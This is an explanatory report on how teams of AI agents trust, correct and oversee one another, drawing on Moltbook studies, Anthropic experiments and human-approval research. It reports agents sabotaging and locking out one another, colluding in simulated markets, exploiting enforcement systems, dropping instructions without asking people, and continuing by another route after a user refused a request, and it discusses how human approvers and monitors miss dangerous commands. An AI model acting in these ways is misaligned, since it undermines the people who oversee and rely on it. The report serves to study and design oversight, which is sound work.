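Agents can't look everything up, so they sometimes have to decide whether to believe each other. Anthropic tested this in two ways in August 2026.

In one test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts because it could not see the conditions itself. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, and a careful agent could work out which scout to ignore. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%.

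The other test, described earlier, reversed the problem by splitting the decisive facts among four agents, who voted on choices such as which property to buy. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models at most 36%. A single agent with all the facts almost never failed. Groups went wrong when agents withheld their own facts or didn't press them, or when the others stuck with the apparent consensus.

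If an agent knows only that one source disagrees with three others, no fixed level of trust is right for both the scattered facts and the lying scout. Telling agents to trust each other more would help with the scattered facts, because a group would be more likely to believe the one member who knows about a property's damp cellar, but it would also make the listener more likely to believe the scout. Telling them to be more sceptical would do the reverse.

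Anthropic points out that human trust is conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. The agents in these tests had no reputation to lose and nobody to appeal to.

Agents could use a difference between the two tests. The lying scout contradicts other reports about the same fact, such as the speed of a route. The agent who knows about the cellar contradicts only the group's conclusion, because nobody else has mentioned the cellar. A reasonable rule would be to trust a source less if its facts repeatedly clash with independent reports, but to look up a new fact that only one agent reports. Neither test included this rule.

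A warning about a particular source is also safer than a general call for scepticism. Becker and colleagues added one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting. When the passage was true, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, with no statistically clear loss. But the models could answer many of these questions without the passage, so ignoring it did little harm. An agent can't do the same for facts it has no other way of knowing, such as whether the cellar is damp in a property it has never seen.

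## Letting agents correct one another

A norm is an expectation about acceptable conduct that a group keeps up through its members' reactions to breaches. Suppose the agents writing the bus guide are expected to give a source for every fare. One of them writes that a day ticket costs $5 and gives no source, so another asks where the figure comes from. The first agent looks it up and corrects it to $6. The others see the exchange and start adding sources too.

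The norm weakens if any of these steps is missing. If nobody notices the missing source, or the writer never answers the question, the wrong fare stays in the guide. If the two agents correct the fare privately, the other agents learn nothing.

A developer can set a norm by writing it into the agents' instructions. Norms can also arise as agents interact, much as groups of agents settled on a shared letter in the naming game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that developed metanorms just by talking. A metanorm is a norm about enforcing norms, such as an expectation that everyone will object to an agent that ignores a violation.

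The platform's software can also enforce a rule. It can refuse any fare that has no source, or accept the fare and then penalise the agent, for example by suspending its right to edit. This enforcement doesn't depend on other agents noticing or caring about a violation, but somebody has to build it. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in a game about contributing to a common fund adopted a rule under which shortfalls would be "automatically adjusted". No software made the adjustment, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply.

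### Objections on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what agents do when nobody organises how they correct one another. As on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote, but people can only watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February.

Two studies found agents objecting to each other's posts. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts for instructions that another agent might act on, and found them in 18.4%. Replies to these posts contained warnings more often than replies to other posts did. But Manik and Wang identified warnings by words such as "unsafe", and instructions by words such as "use", "run" or "should", so harmless advice about writing style could count as risky. The data held only 5,712 comments,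 so at least 85% of the posts had none. Manik and Wang also could not see whether a warning stopped anyone from following an instruction.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied a clearer breach. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts for a token-trading protocol called mbc-20, 96% of that day's posts. Protocol posts appeared in 47 communities unrelated to trading. In 30 of these, agents discussed the protocol in ordinary language, and in 21 of the 30 at least one post complained. One agent wrote, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a data format).

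The 70% complaint rate leaves out the 17 affected communities where nobody discussed the protocol. With those included, agents complained in 45% of affected communities. They also complained in 30 communities that the protocol posts had not reached. So agents can recognise off-topic posts and object to them unprompted, but Feng and colleagues did not measure what effect the complaints had.

They also looked for norms by having a model judge whether clusters of similar posts followed a recognisable convention. The model found at least one such cluster in 130 of 189 communities. However, the token-trading posts also formed such clusters, so the method counts spam with a fixed format as a norm. Agents may share a format even if nobody would object to a different one.

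### Whether the challenged agent comes back

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined what happened after an objection. They matched five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar topics, using Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021 to avoid text that models had written. The table gives averages over the five pairs.

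| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that drew a reply from anyone | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that led to an exchange of several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| Challenges with a direct repair, found by keyword | 2.6% | 0.0% |

These figures exaggerate the relative difference, because the software that detected challenges was less accurate on Moltbook. It searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong", and also for the word "stop". In the paper's example of an unanswered Moltbook challenge, an agent advises AI developers to "Stop trying to compress values into clean rules", which reads more like an elaboration of the previous comment than an objection to it. When GPT-5.4 rechecked 50 detected challenges from each platform, it confirmed 66%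 of those from Reddit and only 22% of those from Moltbook. Many of the Moltbook authors who never came back had therefore not been challenged.

A rough correction divides each rate by the share of detected challenges that were real. It assumes that the false ones never led to a return:

Reddit: 40.9% / 0.66 ≈ 62%

Moltbook: 1.2% / 0.22 ≈ 5.5%

People then return about 11 times as often as agents, instead of 34 times. Zhang and colleagues made the same correction for replies from anyone and got 89% and 8%.

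The keyword search for repairs also missed about half of the real ones, so two model judges read the exchanges in full. GPT-5.4 found a substantive repair after 47.4% of the Reddit challenges and 2.4% of the Moltbook ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found fewer, at 22.2% and 1.5%. The judges agreed well on Moltbook (kappa 0.77) but only moderately on Reddit (0.44). Both found repairs more often on Reddit, but the size of the difference is less certain.

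In a small human check, one trained annotator read 55 Moltbook episodes and found a repair in four. GPT-5.4 found repairs in three of the 55, and Claude in two. The researchers discarded a second annotator's labels because that person had misunderstood the task. Nobody made the same check on the Reddit exchanges.

Moltbook was also only three weeks old, but the gap remained at least tenfold when Zhang and colleagues limited each Reddit community to its first six months.

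Most of the gap probably exists because agents on Moltbook tend to post and move on, rather than because of how they take criticism. On Reddit, authors returned after 43.5% of challenges and after 37.4% of other replies at a similar depth in the same thread. People mostly return because they are having a conversation, and a challenge makes them only slightly more likely to return. The few Moltbook agents that did return often answered well. In a stricter sample, nine challenges had any continuation, and GPT-5.4 judged that five of the nine continuations contained a substantive repair.

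### Letting the agent see the objection

To find out what would help, Zhang and colleagues generated 48,000 replies with GPT-5.4 and three smaller open-weight models. Each model played an agent whose post somebody had challenged. The researchers wrote five posts and a challenge to each, then varied whether the agent could read the challenge, whether a message notified it of a reply, and whether an extra sentence suggested a longer exchange.

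GPT-5.4 showed signs of repair in 7.8% of its replies when the challenge was hidden and 40.9% when it was visible. To check whether the extra text caused the increase, the researchers replaced the challenge with a comment of the same length that challenged nothing, and the rate was 7.3%. In the other models, seeing the challenge raised the rate by 7 to 42 percentage points.

A notification raised the rate by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and by more for two of the other models, but slightly lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B. The sentence suggesting a longer exchange had little effect.

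Unsurprisingly, agents answer objections better when they can read them. A notification is a poor substitute for reading the objection, since half of the replies on which the 7.8% is based came from agents that had received a notification.

The experiment counted phrases such as "sorry", "fair point" and "you're right" as "signs of repair". This measure would include an agent that apologised for a correct fare but not one that quoted the fare table without using such a phrase. The experiment also made every agent write a reply, so it didn't test the main problem on Moltbook, which was that authors did not come back to reply.

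### A procedure for challenges

A developer can build the missing steps into the software that runs the agents.

1. Show the challenge to its target. Put the original statement, the objection and any evidence directly into the context of the agent that made the statement. A notification or a link is not enough.

2. Give that agent a turn to answer before it starts its next task. If it has already finished its work, pass the challenge to whichever agent is now responsible for that part of the document.

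3. Require an answer of a definite kind. The agent must correct the statement, support it with a source, clarify it, or report that it can't settle the question. Until then, the software marks the statement as disputed and stops other agents from building on it.

4. Record the outcome where the whole team will see it: the statement, the challenge, the answer and the evidence. If the statement changed, the record should also list whatever depended on it.

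In the bus guide, the software would show the writer its line about the $5 day ticket and the question about that line's source. After the price was corrected to $6, the record would also point to a sample budget elsewhere in the guide that still used $5.

A program or a third agent should check the answer against its source, as with any other claim. If the writer and the challenger still disagree after one exchange, the question should go to somebody outside the conversation, because otherwise they may argue indefinitely.

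Only the first of the four steps has direct experimental support. The others follow from where exchanges broke down on Moltbook.

Requiring an answer may also pressure an agent into retracting a correct statement. A developer can test for this by planting a few mistaken challenges to correct fares and counting how often the agents back down. The developer may also want to limit how many challenges each agent can raise, since each one takes up a turn.

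### Written rules, penalties and reputations

A written rule may achieve little when agents gain by breaking it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms that each made two products. The agents could collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product. The study compared no rule, a written ban on collusion, and a system that detected signs of collusion and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. Each condition had 90 runs.

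| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The enforced system also told the agents every round what it was monitoring and how to recover from a penalty. Two of the measures it monitored, market concentration and specialisation, also determined the collusion score, so the agents may have learned partly to keep those two measures low. Written rules can work better when agents don't profit from breaking them. In Chen's tests, for example, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context.

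Penalties can also fail to change an agent's behaviour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) put ten Grok agents in a simulated town where they could punch, intimidate, steal and set fires. Over five runs, the agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement and 267 when a proven report led to a penalty.

The total combines two opposite changes. One agent, Anchor, had a profile with the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and its crimes rose from 152 to 249, while the other nine agents' crimes fell from 39 to 18. Only 17 reports led to a penalty, so announcing that penalties existed may have had more effect than the penalties themselves.

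In a later experiment, agents could report crimes from anywhere in the town. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. When the software blocked criminal actions instead, no crimes took place in any run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested software they had designed, and used only one model, but it is plausible that developers should change instructions that push an agent towards a breach, or block the action.

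Penalties imposed by other agents have a mixed record. People playing a game about contributing to a common fund end up contributing about 12 tokens more when they can pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports no such gain among model agents of any size tested. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), punishment stopped free riders from taking over, but only when the offender lost much more than the punisher. When the model set the amounts, the penalties were too weak to stop them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that a model is likely to recognise such games from its training data, so its behaviour in them may not carry over to ordinary work.

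A record of agents' past conduct helps less than one might expect. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others. On their scale, 0 is the result when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

| What the researchers added to the game | Average result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with their history and their earlier partners' history | 0.23 |
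| New partners each round, with their own history only | 0.32 |
| The same partner every round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that could act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depended on conduct | 0.80 |

The agents usually acted selfishly towards partners with a record of selfishness, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own points, so a team with a shared goal may behave better.

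Agents can also turn enforcement to their own advantage. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an edge over competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to do so. Systems designed to prevent this resisted it at similar or lower cost. Developers of agent teams should therefore check whether an agent benefits when its challenge succeeds, because a reviewer that earns credit for every objection has a reason to object to sound work.

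### Conformity, bad norms and shared blind spots

Peer correction depends on agents being willing to disagree with the group. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes conformity in simulated societies of agents, and in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, a minority with the right answer failed to persuade the group more often than it succeeded. A reviewer that has already read three approvals is under the same pressure to agree. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and a challenge should stay open until someone answers it with evidence, even if most of the team is ready to move on.

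A group can also enforce a bad norm. Suppose the bus guide team expects every fare to match its shared summary, and the summary wrongly gives twelve as the age limit for free travel. An agent that consults the fare table and writes "five" has broken the norm. The others object, the agent changes the number back, and the record shows a challenge and a prompt answer. A metanorm would make this worse, because the group would also criticize agents that didn't object.

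The same danger exists when one party controls enforcement. In another experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat, the platform upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and none of the agents' 42 complaints. The agents of the other two organisations complained more on the second day than on the first. No agent proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. The false reports failed when the other organisations could check the records themselves.

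Finally, reviewers that run on one model may all miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss

0.2³ = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot in the model, which makes 10% of all errors invisible to every copy. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but three of them together miss

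0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10%. Adding a hundred more copies would not bring this below 10%.

The size of the blind spot in this example is invented. Anthropic's tests showed that copies of one model often make the same choice, but they did not measure whether copies overlook the same mistakes. A developer can measure this by planting known errors and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers miss nearly the same errors, the second adds little, and the money would be better spent on a reviewer that uses a different model or has access to the original source.

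## Placing people in the exchange

Copies of one model can all overlook the same error, but the person who commissioned the bus guide knows what it is for, which the copies may not. That person can set the purpose, take part in the conversation, approve particular steps or review the result afterwards.

| Role | Drift it can catch | How soon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Work towards an outdated, vague or contradictory goal | Before the work starts, or when the goal changes | Time to think the task through |
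| Taking part | Misunderstood words, missing facts, wandering | Within minutes, while the person is reading | Constant attention |
| Approving steps | An action outside the task or the rules | Just before the action | Agents wait, and the approver tires |
| Reviewing afterwards | False claims, and faults that recur across many runs | Hours or days later | Rework, and some harm that nobody can undo |

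The charity's director could tell the agents that the bus guide is now for tourists, explain in the conversation what "late buses" means, hold back the printing order until the fares are right, or read the printed guide a week later.

In any of these roles, a person has to notice that something is wrong and be able to change it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call these two parts of oversight monitoring and intervening. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they can't prevent. They also distinguish correcting single outputs from watching a system over many tasks. Someone who reviews twenty finished guides may notice that the agents always leave out the night buses, which is hard to see in a single conversation.

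People can mean different roles by "human control." Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared 698 threads from two Reddit communities in early 2026. For people running OpenClaw agents, oversight mostly meant permissions, limits and reliability, while for those discussing Moltbook it was more about whether to trust what agents post and who is responsible for it. The study did not test whether any kind of oversight works.

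### Who may change the purpose

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that people must keep authority over what AI systems are for. Their argument starts from the limits of a system's own record. Suppose the director decided yesterday that the guide should be for tourists, but told nobody. The agents' log is the same as it would be if the director still wanted a guide for residents. A monitor that reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same log doesn't help.

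The missing information must therefore come from outside the record, though not necessarily from a person. In Li and colleagues' example, nobody can tell from a paper's bibliography whether a cited work exists, but a search of the literature settles it. People are essential at the last step, to decide which standard the checks apply and when it may change. Li and colleagues hold that this decision requires authority, which institutions grant under their rules and an AI system doesn't gain by being capable.

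The argument shows less about day-to-day coherence than the paper's title suggests. The point about records applies only when the record leaves the question open. If the agents have written forty messages about layout and no guide, another agent can see that from the log. The conclusion about authority almost follows from the definitions, since the paper covers only systems that serve human purposes and defines the goal as whatever the responsible person or institution has laid down. That establishes who may decide but doesn't show who is best at noticing drift. Li and colleagues themselves say that when a program can fully check the work, as with compiling code, people can do almost no checking during the run.

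The paper also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal forever. Developers usually want to know something much narrower, such as whether a particular group of agents is on task right now, and the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm that can check this. It also doesn't show that people would do better than an algorithm. The paper reports no new experiments.

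Authority over the purpose did matter in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't settle. Ability alone doesn't explain the truces, because the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

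In many of the successful runs, the agents explained the conflict to one another and asked for a human to step in. This was the right request, because talking could end the sabotage but couldn't satisfy all three sets of instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a performance contest, and the losers gave up their instructions. This would count as a success on a measure of coherence, although nobody had asked the people whose instructions were dropped. A developer can avoid much of this by comparing the agents' instructions before the run and telling agents whom to ask when their instructions conflict.

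### How much one person can read

Fifty agents that each write 200 words a minute produce 10,000 words a minute. A person reads about 240 words a minute, so one reader would see 2.4% of the text. Keeping up would take 42 people reading without a break, with no time to check anything. A person following the exchange therefore needs a way to choose what to read. These figures assume that the agents write in words and don't exchange vectors.

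Random sampling works well for detecting widespread drift. Suppose messages average 100 words and 10% of them have drifted off task. A random sample of 30 messages takes 12.5 minutes to read and has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of them. But if an agent orders the wrong print run in a single message, someone who samples all day has only a 2.4% chance of reading it. When agents use the same word to mean different things, sampling short stretches of conversation works better than sampling single messages, since each message may look fine by itself.

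Alerts can flag a rare event, but only if someone has built a detector for that kind of event. False alarms also take time to review. A detector with the error rates of DRIFTJudge, the drift detector described earlier, would raise about 92 alarms per 1,000 messages, 78 of them false. Fifty agents write 1,000 messages in ten minutes, so if each alarm took one minute to judge, reviewing them all would keep more than nine people busy.

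Review at milestones takes much less reading, because the person reads the product and not the conversation. A one-page guide takes about two minutes. The drawback is that agents may have built a lot on an error by then. Li and colleagues give a formula for how far apart milestones can be. If each unit of work, such as one round of editing and testing, is correct with a probability of at least p when everything before it was correct, then the longest stretch that stays entirely correct with probability τ is

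L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.95 and an even chance of a clean stretch (τ = 0.5), L is 13 units. If the developer wants a 90% chance, L falls to 2.

Closer milestones don't automatically make the result safer. Let q be the chance that a check corrects a faulty state. The risk that at least one of k checks leaves an error behind is then at most

1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L) × q]^k

For 100 units with eight checks and q = 0.99, this is 3.8%. Under the same model, a single check at the end fails at most 1% of the time. The final check looks better because the model assumes it can repair mistakes accumulated over 100 units as reliably as those from 13. The model also leaves out the effort of the rework. Li and colleagues list whether intermediate checks are worthwhile as an open question, but they recommend a check before any serious action that can't be reversed.

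### When approval becomes a habit

These calculations assume a reviewer who pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of that assumption. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. In each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was highest early in a session, at about 17%, and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

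Anthropic published these results while making the classifier its default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors is of little use at a milestone. With q = 0.136 in the formula above, the upper limit on the risk rises from 3.8% to about 99%.

Reviewers were more attentive in other studies. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people prompted at run time approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task. That is still high, but less than half the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers let through. In a check on the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case,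 though only 16 people were in the policy group.

Inattentive approval has done damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These reports leave out cases where a reviewer prevented damage.

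A refusal doesn't always work either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests from an agent. The agent then continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A refusal should therefore state what is off limits, not just reject one command.

Approval also causes delay. If each of the fifty agents asks for permission every ten minutes, and each request takes a minute to judge, one person receives 300 requests an hour and can handle 60. After an hour, 240 requests are waiting, so a new one won't get an answer for four hours. The easiest way for the reviewer to clear the queue is to approve requests without reading them.

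Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens as a reviewer tires. Reliability after ℓ reviews is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, right half the time after 50, and right 20% of the time from 65 onwards. In a simulation with 125 proposed actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through.

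Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the general pattern, but they missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, so fewer requests alone would not have made them reliable.

What people are asked to approve may matter as much as how often they are asked. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Part of the gap is probably because most single commands are harmless. But a plan also shows where the work is heading, which is easier for the user to judge than a line of code. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the main agent platforms are moving beyond a choice between approving and rejecting by adding plan review, warnings about irreversible actions, and ways to redirect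 an agent during a task.

Experienced users seem to make a similar change on their own. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong. On complex tasks, the agent also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

### What happened when people took part

Few experiments vary how much people take part in agents' work, and the best-controlled ones use simulated people. No experiment described here randomly assigns real people to long conversations among agents and measures drift.

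*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and research. GPT-4.1 played the human, who often held information that the agents needed. Working as equal partners with this simulated human raised the agents' success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over working alone. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 13% to 67% on research tasks, while the small Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing. All five models are old by late-2026 standards.

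The researchers also limited the simulated human to one kind of input at a time. The first five rows of the table show the percentage of previously failed tasks that succeeded with help. The last row shows the percentage of tasks in which no protected action took place without approval.

| Problem | Answering questions | Commenting on drafts | Approving actions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
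| Missing facts | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Hidden requirements | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people's requirements | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Work that needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A goal that changes midway | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| Actions that need permission | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |

Some rows are based on only a few tasks, so small differences mean little. The 100% shows only that the agents obtained permission, since they would get the same score with an approver who said yes to everything.

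More involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. When the simulated human volunteered information at a fixed point in the coding and research tasks, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to input that was too early, redundant or distracting.

Help with the plan may be especially valuable. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which a user can comment on the agents' plan and later answer their requests for help. On 162 tasks, a simulated user with extra information raised the completion rate from 30.3% to 51.9%. A simulated user played by a smarter model, without the extra information, raised it to 42.6%. With the smarter model, the agents asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks, or about seven, but completed about twenty more tasks than they did without a user. Most of the gain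 must therefore have come from something else, probably the user's comments on the plan.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) documents a field deployment with real people. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, and in the second phase it reported to a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The two sometimes chatted all night and drifted into "eternal transcendence". Nobody was reading at the time, so staff found the problem only the next morning. Stronger instructions eventually fixed it.

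Staff caught other errors by joining in. An engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for delivery in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts, and Cash cancelled it. The agents' agreement had been no protection, since both ran on the same model and neither had raised the law. Cash was also a lenient manager and approved generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more. Claudius had no way to pay, so a person had to make every purchase.

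People also caused drift. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had become the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Agents therefore need to know which people may change the purpose and which are only customers.

Project Vend can't show how much the human help mattered, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the project and ran no comparable shop without human help. Many staff were also trying to trick the agents for fun. The agents may have needed less rescuing since then. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs ran the shop with Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents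 traded goods for staff with no human intervention once the market had opened. But none of its four markets included human approval, so it offers no comparison either.

Moltbook has far more agents, and their owners differ in how they steer them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used irregular posting times as a sign that a person was prompting an agent. In threads that such agents started, the opening post's characteristics faded by half every 0.58 levels of reply, compared with 0.72 in threads started by agents that posted on a regular schedule. At those rates, about 30% and 38%, respectively, would remain after one level of reply. The timing is indirect evidence, and few Moltbook threads go deep, but the result suggests that the effect of a single human prompt doesn't last. Repeated intervention doesn't always work either. In the AI Village, agents kept searching for a mailing list after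 several people had told them it didn't exist.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 Moltbook agents over several months. The agents' output generally became narrower, even though their owners had configured them and could step in. A minority stayed varied, and the researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why. Owners of the more varied agents supplied broad and unusual material, often from their own lives, and changed it when the output became repetitive. Other owners also noticed the repetition but cared less about it. How often owners stepped in did not by itself distinguish the two groups.

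The study is observational, and owners who care about novelty may differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on their agents. Still, it suggests why the unrelated text that Kong and colleagues inserted every 30 rounds had no lasting effect. These owners, by contrast, chose material that gave their agents new topics to discuss, and replaced it once the agents had used it up.

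## Choosing a combination of anchors and testing it

The Moltbook owners who kept their agents varied had one problem, repetition, and chose a remedy for it. A developer can do the same for a team of agents by listing the failures that are likely and serious, then choosing the fewest anchors that address them. Every extra anchor uses tokens, time or attention, and some anchors interfere with each other.

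### Two agents negotiating a purchase

Suppose a company's agent is buying 200 office chairs from a supplier's agent. The buying agent may start acting as the seller, the two agents may mean different things by "price", or the deal may exceed the company's budget.

A response format that has the agent state its role before each message reduces echoing. An order form with separate fields for unit price, tax, delivery cost and date removes most of the ambiguity, so nobody needs to certify what the words mean. Before the agent signs, ordinary software calculates the total and compares it with the budget, and a person approves the finished order if it is large.

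The developer can leave out reminders during the conversation, because most such negotiations end within about ten turns. A shared notes file could reveal to the supplier the most the company will pay. The developer also can't depend on the supplier's agent to correct the buyer's agent, since the supplier profits from some of the buyer's mistakes.

A signed log of the negotiation is useful evidence later, but it won't prevent a bad deal. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, signing every action without enforcing any rule left crime unchanged. Software can enforce only rules it can check, so it can reject a total that exceeds the budget but not a supplier's misleading description of the chairs.

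### A software team running for days

When a team of agents writes software for three days, their contexts are summarized many times, so rules can get lost. The agents may also make incompatible changes or declare the work finished when it isn't.

The developer's software should copy the assignment into each agent's context after every summary. The agents keep their code and task list in a repository, and changes go in only if they pass tests that the agents can't edit. A person reviews the plan at the start and approves any step that is hard to undo.

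Anthropic recommends starting with a lead agent that hands short tasks to subagents, and adding to this structure only where it falls short. The structure's main weakness is that one subagent's discovery reaches the others only through the lead agent. If a subagent checking security finds a flaw in the login code that affects the overall design, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass it on. If such details keep getting lost, a shared file of findings is worth adding.

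An agent that reviews the others' work needs explicit criteria. According to Anthropic, a reviewer told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. The writer and reviewer can also send work back and forth indefinitely, so the developer should limit the number of rounds and decide in advance what happens at the limit, such as asking a person or returning the best attempt with its known faults.

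This team doesn't need a certified vocabulary, because the tests settle most questions of meaning. But a term the tests depend on, such as "active user", still needs a written definition. The team doesn't need penalties or reputations either, because one developer runs all the agents and can block a bad action directly. It's also best not to require approval for every command, since reviewers soon stop paying attention.

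### An open forum of agents with different owners

On an open forum, nobody can give all the agents a common task. The likely failures are large numbers of off-topic posts, objections that nobody answers, and false claims that spread by repetition.

As agents post, the platform can limit how often each one does so, require a source for factual claims, and put every objection directly into the context of the agent whose post it challenges. An agent could satisfy the source rule with an irrelevant link, so moderators should check a random sample of links as well as the posts that the software flags. Owners can supply new material when their agents become repetitive.

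Certifying words between pairs of agents is impractical in a forum with 1,000 agents, because there are 499,500 pairs and the membership keeps changing. A written code of conduct does little when agents gain by breaking it, and penalties didn't change the worst offender's behavior in the simulated town. The platform's owner may have an interest in the outcome of disputes, so members need their own copies of the record.

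### How anchors affect one another

Agreed terms make outside checks easier to apply. If the agents writing the bus guide agree that a "late bus" is one that leaves after ten at night, a program can compare their list of late buses with the timetable. Without that definition, two careful checkers could disagree about whether a delayed afternoon bus belongs on the list.

Agreement among agents can also weaken an outside check that comes after it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct. The models voted independently, then saw one another's verdicts and reasons and voted again, for three rounds. Shu compared rounds on the 291 programs that received a readable verdict from every model each time. These programs were easier than average.

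One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts on these programs from 39.5% to 95.2%, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, 16 of the 24 wrong verdicts had at least one dissenter, which was a useful sign that they needed a closer look. After three rounds, all 22 remaining wrong verdicts were unanimous.

Shu also replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. Before the discussion, this corrected the verdict on two programs. After the discussion, it changed no verdicts, because one vote out of seven can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three.

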